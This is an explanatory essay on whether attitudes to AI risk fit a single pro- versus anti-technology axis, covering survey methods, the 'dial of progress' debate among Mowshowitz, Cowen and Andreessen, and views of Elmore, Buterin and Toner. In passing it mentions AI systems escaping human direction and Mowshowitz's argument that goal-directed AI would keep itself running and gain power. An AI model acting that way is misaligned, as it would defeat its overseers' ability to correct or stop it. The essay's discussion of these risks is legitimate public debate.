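# Whether attitudes to AI risk reduce to a single pro- versus anti-technology axis

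## What would it mean for attitudes to AI risk to lie on one axis?

Attitudes to AI risk are people's judgments about how likely the dangers of artificial intelligence (AI) are, how bad they would be, and what anyone should do about them. Commentators often arrange these attitudes along a single line from enthusiasm for technology to hostility towards it. On this view, people who warn about AI oppose technology, and people who dismiss the warnings support it. The slang of the debate fits this view. A "doomer", a mostly hostile label, is someone who thinks AI may well cause human extinction, while an "accelerationist" wants companies to develop AI as fast as possible. Survey researchers have gathered a good deal of relevant evidence, but the single-line view can mean several things, and evidence for one of them may not be evidence for another.

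Two people can want AI companies to slow down for different reasons. The first distrusts most new technology. She thinks genetically modified crops were a mistake and that AI is another. The second wants more nuclear power, gene editing and housing, and he blames regulators for holding all three back. He makes an exception for AI because he thinks it could kill everyone. A pollster who asked only about the pace of AI would put them in the same place, while one who asked about technology in general would put them at opposite ends of the scale.

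Some real people come close to both positions. The novelist Paul Kingsnorth, in *Writers Against AI* (2026), describes AI as "just the latest phase of the long Industrial Revolution" and asks writers to pledge not to use it in their work or support other writers who do, though he says the book may be the one technology he ever fell in love with. The programmer Jeff Kaufman, in *Conflicted on AI Politics* (2025), places himself "on the side of better technology" and thinks reflexive opposition to building has done real harm in housing, nuclear power and genetically modified crops. Yet he fears that AI will let ordinary people create pandemics, make totalitarian surveillance easier to sustain, and end up controlling critical systems without proper safeguards. He finds many popular complaints about AI unconvincing, including those about its water use and its effect on art. But the people who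 make them would push what he calls a big "AI: faster or slower" lever the same way he would, and he is torn over how hard to argue with them.

A dimension, in the sense that matters here, is a line on which a person's position predicts their answers to many questions. Whether someone wants faster or slower AI is an axis only in a thinner sense. Both kinds of person share a position on it, but that position is a poor predictor of their other views. Knowing that both want slower AI, nobody could guess which of them would welcome a nuclear reactor. Two people can't establish how attitudes vary across a population, though. If people like Kaufman are rare, a single axis from pro- to anti-technology could still describe nearly everyone else.

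### Four claims

Someone who holds that attitudes to AI risk come down to being for or against technology may be making any of four claims:

1. A person's general technology attitude, meaning how far they think science and technology as a whole make the world better or worse, predicts their view of AI.
2. Worries about AI form one scale, so that people who worry more about one danger also worry more about the others.
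3. Public debate forces people onto two sides, whatever they think in private.
4. People ought to judge AI by the standard they apply to technology in general.

The claim about prediction is the easiest to test. Researchers ask the same people about technology and about AI and check whether the answers are correlated. Finding no correlation would refute the claim, and finding one that disappeared among people of the same age, schooling and politics would badly weaken it. A single exception such as Kaufman does neither, because the claim is about a tendency. *Conditional Values* (2026), a study of survey answers from many countries, is typical of the evidence. It reports that belief in the benefits of science and technology carries over into views of AI in most settings, but treats the two as "related but distinct judgments".

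Whether worries about AI form a single scale is a separate question, and it need not involve attitudes to technology in general. Evidence that worries fall into groups, and that a person's level of worry about one group does little to predict their level of worry about another, would count against a single scale.

The claim about public debate concerns how people divide into sides, which can be simpler than their private opinions. A referendum with two options, for example, divides voters into two sides without changing anyone's mind. The most sweeping version of the claim is the single-dial view, on which positions on AI, energy, housing, medicine and other issues amount, in public debate, to a single position for or against progress. A poll of private opinions cannot refute this view, however many dimensions those opinions have. Politicians who campaigned for both more nuclear reactors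 and slower AI development, and kept their supporters, would be better evidence against it.

The remaining claim is about how people ought to judge AI, which surveys cannot settle. Even if everyone judged AI by their feelings about technology, everyone might be making the same mistake. The claim depends on whether AI differs from other technologies in a way that ought to matter. *AI risks are not fundamentally unique*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, argues that it does not. Its author notes that advocates of a pause in AI often say they support technology and growth, with AI as the one exception. The author replies that simple growth models predict growth rates will rise tenfold or more once AI can substitute for human labor. AI would then drive nearly all innovation, so stopping it would amount to stopping technology, much as a pause on electricity in 1880 would have held up most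 of what followed. The author also compares human extinction to farming's destruction of whole hunter-gatherer cultures. For those cultures it was the end of the world, but a larger world carried on, and in the author's view a larger world of digital minds would likewise carry on after the end of the human species.

Both steps can be disputed, on different grounds. The first is a question of economics, which time may settle. A commenter under the post expects economic growth comfortably above 5% a year even if AI's basic intelligence stopped rising at its 2027 level, because businesses would keep adapting existing systems to robotics; the post's author doubts it. The second step depends on values. Anyone who thinks the death of every living human is a harm of a different order from the loss of a culture, whatever minds come afterwards, already has a reason to treat the two differently.

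### Which danger, and which question

"AI risk" is a loose term. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), a survey of the science backed by more than 30 countries and international organizations, sorts the dangers by cause. Malicious use includes criminal content, manipulation, cyberattacks, and biological and chemical weapons. Malfunctions include unreliability and loss of control, in which AI systems escape human direction. Systemic risks are effects on society, such as those on jobs and on people's ability to run their own lives.

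People arguing in public more often sort AI risks by time and scale. They separate present-day harms, which AI already causes or soon will, such as bias, false information, surveillance and lost jobs, from extinction risk, the chance that AI kills all humans. Survey questions often combine extinction with permanent loss of human control. Sorting this way does not separate misuse from malfunction, because extinction could come from a terrorist's engineered virus, which is misuse, or from a system that nobody can switch off, which is malfunction. Neither scheme shows which worries people hold together. Kaufman takes unemployment, scams and cheating at school seriously, along with pandemics, but dismisses the complaints about water and art, so he worries about some present-day harms and not others.

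A pollster asking about a given danger needs to separate at least four judgments: how likely the harm is, how bad it would be, whether the benefits of AI outweigh its risks, and what governments or companies should do. A passage from the safety report, quoted in ASIS's *2026 international safety report*, similarly lists "mechanisms, severity, and likelihood" as separate things to understand about a risk. People can agree on some of these judgments and disagree on others. For example, two people might both put the chance of catastrophe at 10% and both expect cures for most diseases if all goes well, yet one wants to press on for the sake of the cures while the other wants to wait until the chance of catastrophe is lower.

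This point came up in the comments on *The technology bucket error*, another Effective Altruism Forum post. One commenter, who hopes that AI will bring great wealth and defeat aging, asked why anyone would treat AI as an exception to the general trend of technology doing good unless they thought disaster probable. Another replied that a person can expect AI to be good on balance and still find a 10% chance of catastrophe far too high. The reply separates the likelihood of disaster, the net benefit of AI and the choice of policy, which the question had treated as a single issue.

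Published surveys often don't separate different attitudes to AI. *What Does the Public Think About AI?* (Dreksler, Law and colleagues, 2025) lists the questions pollsters have used to measure a general attitude to AI. These include whether people support its development, whether they feel concerned or excited, whether AI will be good or bad for society, and whether its benefits outweigh its risks. Many surveys rely on a single such question, and Dreksler and colleagues knew of no study that had systematically compared answers to the different questions. Surveys also differ in whether they ask about facial recognition, AI in medicine, or "AI" with no further detail.

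A balance question can hide differences between people who give the same answer. In one British survey that Dreksler and colleagues cite, the most common answer, at 43%, was that risks and benefits were equal. Someone who expects little from AI either way could give that answer, and so could someone who expects it to cure cancer and perhaps also to end civilization. Researchers call the second attitude ambivalence, and a single line from "good" to "bad" can only place it in the middle, next to indifference.

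### How to tell one dimension from two

The claims about prediction and about one scale both rest on correlation, which measures how closely two sets of answers move together. It runs from −1 (one always falls in step as the other rises) through 0 (no straight-line connection) to 1 (both always rise in step). Squaring it gives the share of the variance, or spread, in one set of answers that can be predicted from the other. A correlation of 0.7 accounts for 49% of the variance, while a correlation of 0.3, which many survey researchers would be pleased to find, accounts for 9%.

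Factor analysis finds how few dimensions can account for the correlations among many answers. The shares in the following invented example come from principal components analysis, a closely related method with simpler arithmetic.

A pollster might ask people to rate six worries about AI from 0 to 10. Three are about present-day harms (bias, false information and lost jobs), and three are about larger disasters (an engineered pandemic, loss of control and extinction). The pollster could then rescale the answers to each question to have a variance of 1, so the total variance is 6. If the answers to different questions were uncorrelated, any single dimension would account for a sixth of the total variance, or about 17%.

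Now suppose that every pair of worries correlates at 0.49. The first dimension is then a person's overall level of worry. It accounts for 1 + (5 × 0.49) = 3.45 of the 6 units of variance, or 57.5%. Each of the other five dimensions accounts for only 8.5%, so a single score summarizes the six worries fairly well.

Suppose instead that worries correlate at 0.6 inside each group of three and at only 0.1 across the groups. Overall worry now carries 1 + (2 × 0.6) + (3 × 0.1) = 2.5 units, about 42%. The second dimension is the difference between the two groups, which shows whether a person worries more about the present-day harms or the disasters. It carries 1 + (2 × 0.6) − (3 × 0.1) = 1.9 units, about 32%. A pollster who kept only the overall score would lose a dimension nearly as large as the one they kept. For example, someone who answers 9 on each present-day harm and 3 on each disaster averages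 6, as does someone who answers the other way round or answers 6 throughout.

A single score would misplace people who are above average on one group of worries and below average on the other. If answers follow a bell curve, about 46% of people in the two-group survey fit this description. It would be 50% if the two groups were unrelated. The table compares this result with two cases in which all pairs correlate equally, at 0.49 in one and 0.30 in the other.

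| Correlations among the six worries | First dimension | Second dimension | Alpha | People above average on one group and below on the other |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All pairs at 0.49 | 57.5% | 8.5% | 0.85 | 23% |
| All pairs at 0.30 | 42% | 12% | 0.72 | 31% |
| 0.6 inside two groups, 0.1 across | 42% | 32% | 0.72 | 46% |

Asking more questions would shrink the mismatches in the first two rows, because they come only from the quirks of single questions, but most of the mismatches in the last row would remain.

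The "Alpha" column gives Cronbach's alpha, the figure researchers most often report when they add several answers into one score. It estimates the score's reliability, which is roughly how little the score would change if the pollster swapped the questions for others of the same kind. In its standardized form, alpha equals the number of questions times their average correlation, divided by 1 plus the average correlation times one less than the number of questions. Because the formula uses only the average of the correlations, the two-group survey, whose average is 0.30, has the same alpha of 0.72 as the survey in which all pairs correlate at 0.30. The first dimension is also the same in both surveys, at 42%, so only the second dimension shows the difference between them.

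The psychologist Cortina (1993), in *What Is Coefficient Alpha?*, used four questions to make the same point, that alpha reflects how strongly answers correlate on average but not whether they form one group or two. When all pairs correlate at .30, alpha is .63. When the questions form two pairs, with correlations of .70 inside each pair and .10 across, alpha is also .63. Alpha also rises with the number of questions. Three questions need an average correlation of .57 to reach an alpha of .80, while ten need only .28. Cortina cites a simulation in which ten questions that drew on five unrelated dimensions reached .81, above the .70 that many researchers accept. Some researchers have still treated a high alpha as evidence of a single dimension. *Cronbach's alpha in mathematics education research* quotes a study that took alphas of 0.90 to 0.92 as a sign that its questionnaire "is measuring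 one construct".

Cortina recommends looking for the dimensions first and then using alpha to measure how strong a single dimension is. He also cautions that a single dimension can be weak. An analysis may find just one dimension among six questions that correlate at only .10, but that dimension would account for 25% of the variance and predict very little.

A general attitude to technology can predict views of AI even if worries about AI do not form one scale. The two-group survey could include a seventh question, on whether technology makes the world better. If it correlated at −0.3 with each of the six worries, that shared link alone would produce a correlation of about 0.09 between worries in different groups, almost all of the 0.1 in the example. The seventh question would correlate at about −0.46 with the average of all six worries, accounting for a little over a fifth of the variance.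 A researcher could fairly report that people who view technology favorably worry less about AI, even though the worries would still fall into two groups.

The reverse can happen too. All six worries could correlate at 0.49 because people differ in how much they trust large companies. Those who distrust them would expect AI to eliminate jobs, spread falsehoods and get out of control, while those who trust them would expect none of this. Opinions would then lie on one axis, but a person's views on vaccines or nuclear power might not predict their position on it. Party loyalty or a habit of choosing high numbers on surveys could also produce a single axis. Factor analysis can identify the axis but not what it represents, so researchers have to ask the same people about something other than AI to find out.

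## Why do some writers say there is only one dial of progress?

The fullest statement of the single-dial view is *The Dial of Progress*, a June 2023 essay by the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz. He built his theory on the possibility that people hold varied opinions in private but public argument allows only two. The economist Tyler Cowen and the venture capitalist Marc Andreessen, both of whom he admired, had just published arguments against worrying about AI that struck him as bizarrely poor. He wanted to explain why clever, well-meaning people might argue that way.

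In his reconstruction, they think public debate in 2023 could not handle nuance. If someone said "build houses and power plants freely, but restrict the most powerful AI systems", voters and officials would hear either "more progress" or "less". They also think a society has, in practice, one setting for how much people can build and invent without asking permission, so restrictions on AI, energy and housing rise and fall together. On this view, anyone who talks about the dangers of AI, however narrow the rule they want, helps the side that wants more permits for everything. They won't get the narrow rule either, because legislators will pass something that protects established companies and hampers everyday uses of AI without removing the danger. Someone who believes all this and wants progress should support every kind of it, including AI, and should judge an argument by its effect on the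 dial, whether or not it is true.

On the podcast EconTalk (2023), Mowshowitz explained why AI might attract such loyalty. He said regulators had spent decades turning the dial down for housing, roads and power plants. AI was one of the few fields where progress was still almost unrestricted, because hardly anyone had paid attention to it until recently. Someone who has given up on the other fields may see AI as the last chance for growth.

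Mowshowitz accepts only part of the theory he describes. He thinks the single dial "somewhat exists", and he would turn it up about as far as it goes, even knowing that AI might then kill everyone. He expects a richer and calmer society to make better decisions, including about AI. He would prefer separate dials for AI and for everything else, and he wants narrow safeguards against extinction. His own opinions don't fit on a single axis from pro- to anti-technology, but the theory is only about what people can communicate in public.

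### The Covid precedent

The idea grew out of an online exchange on March 31, 2020. The economist Robin Hanson had proposed letting small groups of low-risk people deliberately infect themselves with Covid and then isolate, so that immunity would build up at a controlled pace. Cowen treated this as roughly equivalent to the weak lockdown in the Netherlands. Hanson protested that he had never suggested letting the virus run wild. Cowen answered that politics would filter the proposal, that Hanson would not control the result, and that "only a very blunt set of messages can be sent". He said that permission for a careful experiment would get mixed up with calls to let the disease spread.

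Mowshowitz saw the same thing throughout the pandemic. One camp always wanted more precautions and the other always wanted a return to normal, and they fought over where to set a single dial. Russ Roberts, the economist who hosts EconTalk, encountered this at a party. He had stopped after three vaccine doses because he thought each further dose would do him less good, and another guest warned him not to let his politics get in the way of his health.

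Mowshowitz himself gives a counterexample from Covid. Advice on masks, surfaces and meeting outdoors became more exact, and people learned to single out risky activities such as singing. He credits those who kept saying that they supported the sensible version of a rule and opposed the foolish one. A single dial can't represent that change, because someone who stops disinfecting groceries and opens a window instead gets better at avoiding Covid without becoming more or less cautious about it.

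Andreessen remembers the pandemic differently. In *An Interview with Marc Andreessen about AI*, which Ben Thompson recorded for his newsletter Stratechery in June 2023, he complains that scientists knew by the summer of 2020 that the virus was airborne, but public discussion and policy didn't change. He also calls masking a total waste of time, which goes further than the evidence supports, since a well-fitted N95 mask filters out most airborne particles.

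Official rules may well have lagged while ordinary advice improved, in which case both accounts are partly right. Timing also seems to matter. One reader of Zvi Mowshowitz's blog recalled that the sides on masks and vaccines took a while to form, and that more nuance became possible once the danger felt less immediate. Cowen made his remark in the first weeks of an emergency, when the case for it was strongest, so the pandemic is weaker evidence about the argument over AI, which has gone on for years.

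### What Cowen and Andreessen wrote

Cowen had already given his own reasons in *Existential risk, AI, and the inevitable turn in human history*, a March 2023 post on Marginal Revolution, the blog he co-founded. The post argues for what he calls "radical agnosticism". Nobody at the start of printing or of the fossil fuel era foresaw where it would lead, he argues, so every specific story about AI's distant effects is improbable, including extinction. He thinks long arguments about AI's effects drift towards pessimism because destruction is easier to describe than a working society. He also denies that anyone can choose to keep things as they are. He says the calm that most Americans have known is ending anyway, and the remaining question is whether they will gain something from the disruption. He concludes that "we should take the plunge", because waiting would let China catch up and he sees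 no prospect of an international agreement.

Most of this is an argument about prediction, not about how audiences hear a message. Its obvious weakness is that anyone who can't foresee what a new kind of intelligence will do can't foresee that it will be safe either. On the blog For Our Posterity, a critic who had debated Cowen in person also rejected the choice between stasis and plunging ahead. He agreed that AI would go ahead and that America must beat China, but argued that people still had to work out how to control such a powerful weapon.

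One passage in Cowen's post does fit the single-dial view. He asks what kind of civilization would turn away from more intelligence, and wonders whether one with so little confidence might perish with or without AI. He is treating a decision about AI as a decision about the character of a whole society. Yet the same post endorses work on alignment, the effort to make AI systems do what people intend, and Cowen says he has funded some of it. On Mowshowitz's theory, such exceptions should be made in private, but Cowen made his on a widely read blog.

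Cowen's June 2023 newspaper column, *What the AI 'extinction' warning gets wrong*, is closer to the pattern. It responds to a one-sentence statement from the Center for AI Safety, a nonprofit, that called extinction risk from AI a global priority on a level with pandemics and nuclear war. Cowen says briefly that he does not think AI's current path poses such a risk, but the rest of the column is mostly about how the statement will be received. He writes that hardly any signers came from the Midwest or the South, and that a congressional aide would want to know where the car dealers and community bankers were. He adds that some signers were building AI themselves and that the statement recommended no policy.

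This is an argument about political effect, as the theory predicts, but the first effect Cowen lists does not fit it. He predicts that talk of extinction will bring in national security officials, who will insist on American superiority, and he calls this "an argument for accelerating AI research". He shares their wish for American dominance. If he is right, warning about AI speeds up its development, and someone who cared only about turning the dial up should have welcomed the statement.

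Another possible motive is distrust of experts. *Second-guess AI 'experts'* (Cowen, 2023) begins with the failures of public health officials during Covid. According to Mowshowitz on EconTalk, Cowen denies that he is doing what the theory describes. Cowen also argued, in a Dwarkesh Podcast interview at the 2024 Progress Conference, that AI would not bring explosive economic growth, which would be an odd position if he saw AI as civilization's last chance. He has expressed doubts about catastrophe outside the 2023 pieces too, telling the magazine *The Point* that he had "never been convinced that AI will rise up and destroy the world" (quoted in The Book Haven's *Tyler Cowen*, a post on a Stanford blog).

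Andreessen (2023) fits the theory better. *Why AI Will Save the World* calls the fear of AI a moral panic like those over electric light, cars and radio. It compares the campaigners to the Baptists and bootleggers of Prohibition, when sincere reformers won a ban on alcohol and smugglers made fortunes from it. He thinks people with real fears about AI are lending legitimacy to large companies that want rules to keep out competitors, and that this happens even when the reformers are right. This is almost exactly the step in Mowshowitz's argument where a request for a narrow rule produces one that favors insiders.

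Andreessen also had politics in mind. *VC billionaire Marc Andreessen says he wrote ‘Why AI will save the world’* (Shin, 2023) reports that he wrote the essay because a "hysterical freakout" had reached Washington. But he doesn't treat AI as a single question. He considers five dangers, dismisses four and accepts the last, that AI will help bad people do bad things. He dismisses extinction on the grounds that AI is mathematics and code that people own and control, so the idea that it might decide to kill anyone is a "category error". He adds that those who predict extinction offer no test that could prove them wrong. Mowshowitz disagreed about how AI would behave, replying on EconTalk that people will give AI systems goals, and that a system with a goal has reason to keep itself running and to gain power.

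Thompson put the theory to Andreessen almost directly in the Stratechery interview. He asked whether Andreessen was skeptical because he thought the risk did not exist, because he thought AI was inevitable, or because he took from Covid the lesson that society cannot find a reasonable middle path. Andreessen said that he approached the matter as an engineer and found only speculation. He said he would change his mind if an AI started doing devious things that it had decided on for itself. When Thompson asked whether he blocked critics on Twitter to rally his side, Andreessen replied that he was only choosing what to read.

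Such denials prove little, since someone who cheered for strategic reasons would be unlikely to admit it. This also makes the theory hard to refute from what people say in public. When a reader pointed out that Cowen argues with nuance about immigration, Mowshowitz replied that the theory allows some nuance, which made it even harder to refute. Another reader's simpler explanation was that both men had probably settled on a conclusion long before considering the arguments in detail. Roberts suggested that people who have always favored progress want to stay loyal to that group. Mowshowitz partly agreed, saying that most economists who oppose AI rules are following a habit of mind that has usually served them well, rather than scheming.

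Andreessen's manifesto of October 2023 supports this reading. Axios' *Marc Andreessen's AI manifesto hurts his own cause* (2023) quotes a passage in which he lists "existential risk", "sustainability", "tech ethics" and "de-growth" among the names of a single six-decade campaign "against technology and against life". Andreessen seems to believe that these concerns are one thing, whereas Mowshowitz's theory was about people who see the differences and blur them for effect. In Faster, Please!'s *My long read Q&A with Marc Andreessen on the importance of techno-optimism*, he explains the manifesto by pointing to the years from 1880 to 1940, which brought electricity, cars and telephones. On this view, AI is one more technology in that series. The Axios headline suggests, though, that cheering for everything can also put people off, so it may not move the dial towards progress.

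His firm, a16z, still promotes the position. In January 2026 it re-released *AI Will Save The World with Marc Andreessen and Martin Casado* (2023), a conversation in which Andreessen argues that open markets should shape AI and that fears of catastrophe are misplaced.

### Do rules on AI spread to other fields?

Mowshowitz argues that calling for a narrow AI safety rule does two kinds of harm. It produces a clumsy rule instead, and it makes houses and reactors harder to build. Only the second harm depends on there being a single dial. Without that spillover, AI has its own dial, which people can turn down while turning the others up.

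Some invented numbers show how much each harm matters. Suppose a good safety rule is worth 100 units, a clumsy one costs 20, and campaigning costs another 5 through spillover. If the campaign produces the good rule with probability *p* and the clumsy one otherwise, it is worth running when

100*p* − 20(1 − *p*) − 5 > 0,

which requires *p* to be above about 21%. With no spillover the threshold is still about 17%. But if the good rule is worth 1,000, because it would prevent a real danger of extinction, the threshold falls to about 2.5% even with the spillover. A believer in the dial therefore can't avoid asking how dangerous AI is, because the case for keeping quiet depends on the answer.

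On EconTalk, Mowshowitz said that restrictions spill over because each new permit requirement strengthens the people who favor permits and makes the next one look normal. If hairdressers need a license, it becomes hard to say why other workers should not. He said freedom spreads in the same way, because people who see the benefits of building come to expect more of it. He offered no data, and Roberts found the theory interesting but said he had no idea whether it was right. The licensing example also shows only that old, familiar rules can serve as precedents. It is less clear that a rule for an unusually frightening technology would do so, since its supporters could justify it by what makes that technology unusual.

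Andreessen's essay makes a related argument about speech. He writes that once social media companies had a system for removing the worst content, governments and activists demanded more and more removals, and that the same people are now making the same demands of AI. He calls the slippery slope "an inevitability". Fortune (2023) pointed out that he gave no specific example of such censorship going too far in AI. Even if he is right, he describes restrictions spreading from one kind of speech to another, not to an unrelated field such as housing.

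Nuclear power is a more promising example. In the Stratechery interview, Thompson blames the precautionary principle, the idea that developers must show a technology is safe before anyone uses it, for keeping nuclear power scarce and so worsening climate change. Andreessen adds that many of the physicists who campaigned against nuclear weapons also campaigned against nuclear power. If fear of bombs held back reactors, that fear spilled over to another technology and did real harm. But bombs and reactors share their physics, some of their materials and the word "nuclear", and neither man tries to show that the fear spread to non-nuclear fields.

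Comparing France with the United States makes a single dial look doubtful. France gets most of its electricity from nuclear reactors but bans its farmers from growing genetically modified corn. In the United States, more than 90% of the corn is genetically modified, but utilities built hardly any new reactors for decades. If one dial controlled both fields, one of these countries ought to be ahead in both. One field could still affect the other, but too weakly to overcome France's lack of oil or the influence of its small farmers.

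Gene technology also provides an example of a narrow warning that did not broaden into opposition to the whole field. In 1974 a group of American biologists asked colleagues to pause certain experiments that combined DNA from different organisms. The National Institutes of Health issued safety rules in 1976 and relaxed them within a few years, as experience eased early fears, and a large biotechnology industry followed. This is only partly a counterexample, because much of the work went on among scientists and a single agency, and Mowshowitz agrees that nuance is possible in such settings.

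Even if a researcher found restrictions rising together across many fields, they could have a common cause. The National Environmental Policy Act of 1970, for example, made federal agencies write environmental reviews for roads, pipelines and power plants alike. Another of Zvi's readers blamed comfort, arguing that people who have escaped poverty, but not by much, come to dread any variation in their lives. In either case, restrictions would rise together even though a campaign for AI rules would have no effect on housing. A better test would start with a field where rules tightened for a reason specific to it, such as an accident, and check whether rules in unrelated fields then tightened more in that country than elsewhere. None of the three men offers such a test, so the spillover claim remains a plausible guess.

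### Who makes the debate blunt?

One reader of the essay thought it blamed the wrong people. Early in the pandemic, officials could have explained that masks were scarce and that hospitals needed them most. Instead, the public heard that masks did not work, and later that they did, with little about how strong the evidence was. The reader thought that elites on both sides assumed ordinary people could follow only one dial, and so simplified their messages to the point of being wrong. In the reader's view, the single-dial view then lets elites attribute the resulting crudeness to the public.

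The objection matters because believing the theory can make it true. If supporters of technology treat every proposed AI rule as an attack on progress, people who want a narrow rule gain nothing by being precise. They have more reason to join forces with people who dislike technology in general, and their opponents can then cite that alliance against them. Each side can honestly say that it is adapting to the other. Jeff Kaufman is at an early stage of this process, since he is unsure how hard to argue with bad complaints about AI when the people making them want the same slowdown he does.

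Mowshowitz's proposed solution is a set of bargains. In the first, both sides would talk candidly about how far the theory is true and what evidence would settle it. In the second, people worried about extinction would put less effort into mass campaigns and more into persuading AI companies and officials, and believers in the dial would privately support those efforts at persuasion. The third would replace calls to slow down with calls to spend as much on safety as on making AI more capable. He takes this idea from the writer Jason Crawford and from Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of neural networks, who suggested roughly equal spending. In the last, people worried about extinction would campaign harder for housing, energy, immigration and medical research. In return, Cowen and others would also concentrate on those subjects, and would decline to discuss extinction in public rather than make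 bad arguments about it.

Nobody can enforce such terms. Another commenter warned that a mass movement against AI might arise whether or not specialists wanted one, and that it might be more foolish without their help. Cowen cannot speak for Andreessen either. The last bargain is the easiest to begin because it needs no partner. Anyone can campaign for reactors and apartment buildings while asking for limits on AI.

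## Which views of AI do not fit between pro- and anti-technology?

People who campaign for reactors and apartment buildings but want limits on AI need a reason to treat AI differently. Holly Elmore, who campaigns for a pause in AI development, offered one in 2023. She thinks enthusiasts and skeptics of technology both commit a "bucket error", which means putting separate things into one mental bucket. In the standard example, a little girl believes that being a writer includes spelling correctly. When someone points out a misspelled word, she cries and denies it, because she thinks admitting the mistake would mean she can't be a writer.

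### Is technology one kind of thing?

Elmore points out that a plow, a butterfly hair clip, a computer virus and a glucose monitor are all technology. Their common features are too abstract to be much use in predicting whether the next invention will help or hurt people. She thinks the benefits of progress as a whole have outweighed the harms so far, and that people who fear it take for granted the older inventions they rely on. But she objects to using that record to predict how AI will turn out.

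Her main historical evidence is that governments have banned or restricted chemical weapons and nuclear bombs without holding the world back. Enthusiasts who list the inventions that past critics wrongly feared tend to leave these out, she says, because they don't count weapons as technology. She thinks "weapon" or, for future systems, "alien mind" would describe AI as accurately as "technology" does, and that someone who started from either description would make a gloomier forecast.

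Bans on chemical weapons show that governments can restrict one technology without slowing others, which counts against a single pro- versus anti-technology axis. But the bans are a weaker guide to AI. Governments gave up almost nothing by banning chemical weapons, which do little except kill, whereas limits on AI might delay cures for diseases.

One commenter on Elmore's post defended "technology is usually good" as a rule of thumb, comparing it with the rule against lying. Someone who thinks lying is usually bad may still lie when the case for it is strong, and the rule is a reminder of how strong that case needs to be. The commenter also suspects that many people, perhaps most, are too gloomy about new inventions while happily using those of the previous decade, and that this affects how they see AI. This defense puts the burden of proof on people who want an exception, but they may still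 be able to meet it, and Elmore thinks a mind more intelligent than any human is reason enough. The commenter, who is not an accelerationist, thinks AI may turn out to be the best technology ever but considers the existential risk from it far too high, and supports safety research and careful regulation.

Another commenter argued that a new thing with no track record should be compared with a broad category. Since nobody had yet built an AI that matched people at everything, the commenter thought the only justified comparison was with all technology, whose record the commenter considered good. Comparing such an AI to a self-replicating bioweapon, in this view, assumed knowledge that nobody had. The commenter likened the choice to a bone marrow transplant, which can kill as many as two-thirds of patients but is still worth accepting if refusal means certain death.

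The transplant is a poor analogy for this argument. A doctor who quotes that death rate is basing it on past transplants. The record of medicine as a whole would sound much more reassuring but wouldn't help the patient. The choice is also easy only because the patient will die without the transplant. Humanity as a whole is not in that position, though people who hope AI will defeat aging might say that everyone alive is.

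A good record can also mislead when disasters are rare and very large. Suppose 99 inventions in 100 are each worth +10 and the remaining one is worth −2,000. Nearly all the inventions are good, yet their average value is −10.1. A historian who had seen only the first 99 would have no warning of the last. Elmore adds that no historian could record an invention that killed everyone. This doesn't show that AI is the hundredth invention, and neither does calling it a weapon or an alien mind, since someone has to justify each comparison. A general attitude to technology is a reasonable starting point for a person who knows nothing else about AI. Elmore argues that people can learn more by studying what a more intelligent system could do and how anyone might stop it.

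### The same values and opposite policies

Two people can feel the same about technology, want the same future and still disagree about whether to delay AI. In an invented example, Ada and Ben both value a good outcome at +100 and a catastrophe at −2,000, and both think a delay would cost 5. Ada thinks that delay would cut the chance of catastrophe from 10% to 2%. Without a delay, the expected value of building AI is

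(0.9 × 100) − (0.1 × 2,000) = −110,

and with one it is

(0.98 × 100) − (0.02 × 2,000) − 5 = 53.

Ben thinks the chance is only 0.1% and that a delay would cut it to 0.02%. Cora, who shares their values, agrees with Ada about the danger but thinks a delay would barely reduce it.

| | Risk without delay | Risk with delay | Value without delay | Value with delay | Wants delay? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
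| Ada | 10% | 2% | −110 | 53 | Yes |
| Ben | 0.1% | 0.02% | 97.9 | 94.6 | No |
| Cora | 10% | 9.9% | −110 | −112.9 | No |

Cora is a hundred times more worried than Ben, but a pollster would group her with him if the only question were about delay, and with Ada if it were about the danger. Replacing a catastrophe with a good outcome gains 2,100 units, so each percentage point of risk that a delay removes gains 21. A delay that loses 5 units is therefore worthwhile if it removes more than about 0.24 points. Ada expects it to remove 8 points, Ben 0.08 and Cora 0.1, so it is worthwhile only by Ada's estimate.

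Enthusiasts for technology mind waiting more, so the calculation could represent their enthusiasm as a larger loss from delay. Ada would favor delay until that loss passed 168, which is more than a good outcome is worth to her. Ben would start to favor it if the loss fell from 5 to below about 1.7. If real people reasoned like this, their general attitude to technology would influence their policy views most when they thought catastrophe unlikely, and hardly at all when they thought it likely and preventable.

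The example takes the probabilities as given, but people's attitudes to technology may influence their estimates. Someone who has always loved new machines may guess 0.1%, while someone who has always distrusted them may lean towards 10%. Liking for technology would then affect policy views through the probabilities. The arithmetic shows that policy views need not follow from how much someone likes technology, but surveys are needed to measure how often the two differ.

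### Technologists who fear AI

Vitalik Buterin, a co-founder of the cryptocurrency network Ethereum, answered Andreessen's manifesto with an essay, *My techno-optimism* (Buterin, 2023). Andreessen would agree with much of it. Buterin considers the harm from even a ten-year delay in technology "incredibly high". His chart of life expectancy over the past century shows dips for the world wars, the Spanish flu and China's Great Leap Forward, but the gains from food, sanitation and medicine are far larger. He makes an exception for AI, however, which he calls "fundamentally different from other tech", and he takes the danger of extinction seriously.

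Buterin uses three drawings in the essay to explain how he combines these opinions. In the anti-technology picture, safety lies behind and dystopia ahead. In the accelerationist picture, danger lies behind and utopia ahead. Buterin's own picture has danger behind and several paths ahead, some good and some bad. In the first two pictures, a person can only move forward or back along a line, so there is nothing to argue about except speed. Buterin wants to argue about direction, and he doubts that the pursuit of profit alone will lead to a good one.

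His policy is "d/acc", in which *d* stands for defensive, decentralized or differential and *acc* for acceleration. He wants people to speed up technologies that protect against threats such as disease, cyberattacks and false information, so that defenders stay ahead of attackers. Because he wants much faster progress in some fields and unusual care in another, his view does not fit at a midpoint between pro- and anti-technology. The policy's weakness is that many inventions help both attackers and defenders. A program that finds flaws in software helps whoever runs it first, and somebody has to decide in advance which technologies count as defensive.

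Buterin also asked his followers to suppose that a technology was too dangerous to leave open to everyone, and to choose between letting one organization monopolize it and delaying it by ten years. Large majorities chose delay on all three platforms he used, for each of the three monopolists he proposed. The respondents were volunteers choosing between two options, so the poll can't show what the public thinks. But people who follow a cryptocurrency founder are unlikely to be hostile to technology in general, so their answers suggest that distrust of concentrated power, and not only distrust of technology, can lead people to favor delay.

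Helen Toner, a former member of OpenAI's board, is also worried about concentrated power. She borrows a distinction from Virginia Postrel's 1998 book *The Future and Its Enemies* between "dynamism", where many people experiment and compete under a few stable rules, and "stasis", where authorities plan the future to keep it under control. Toner takes the dangers of AI seriously but thinks much work on AI safety leans towards stasis, for example by favoring a small number of AI companies. She wants safety measures that leave room for experiment.

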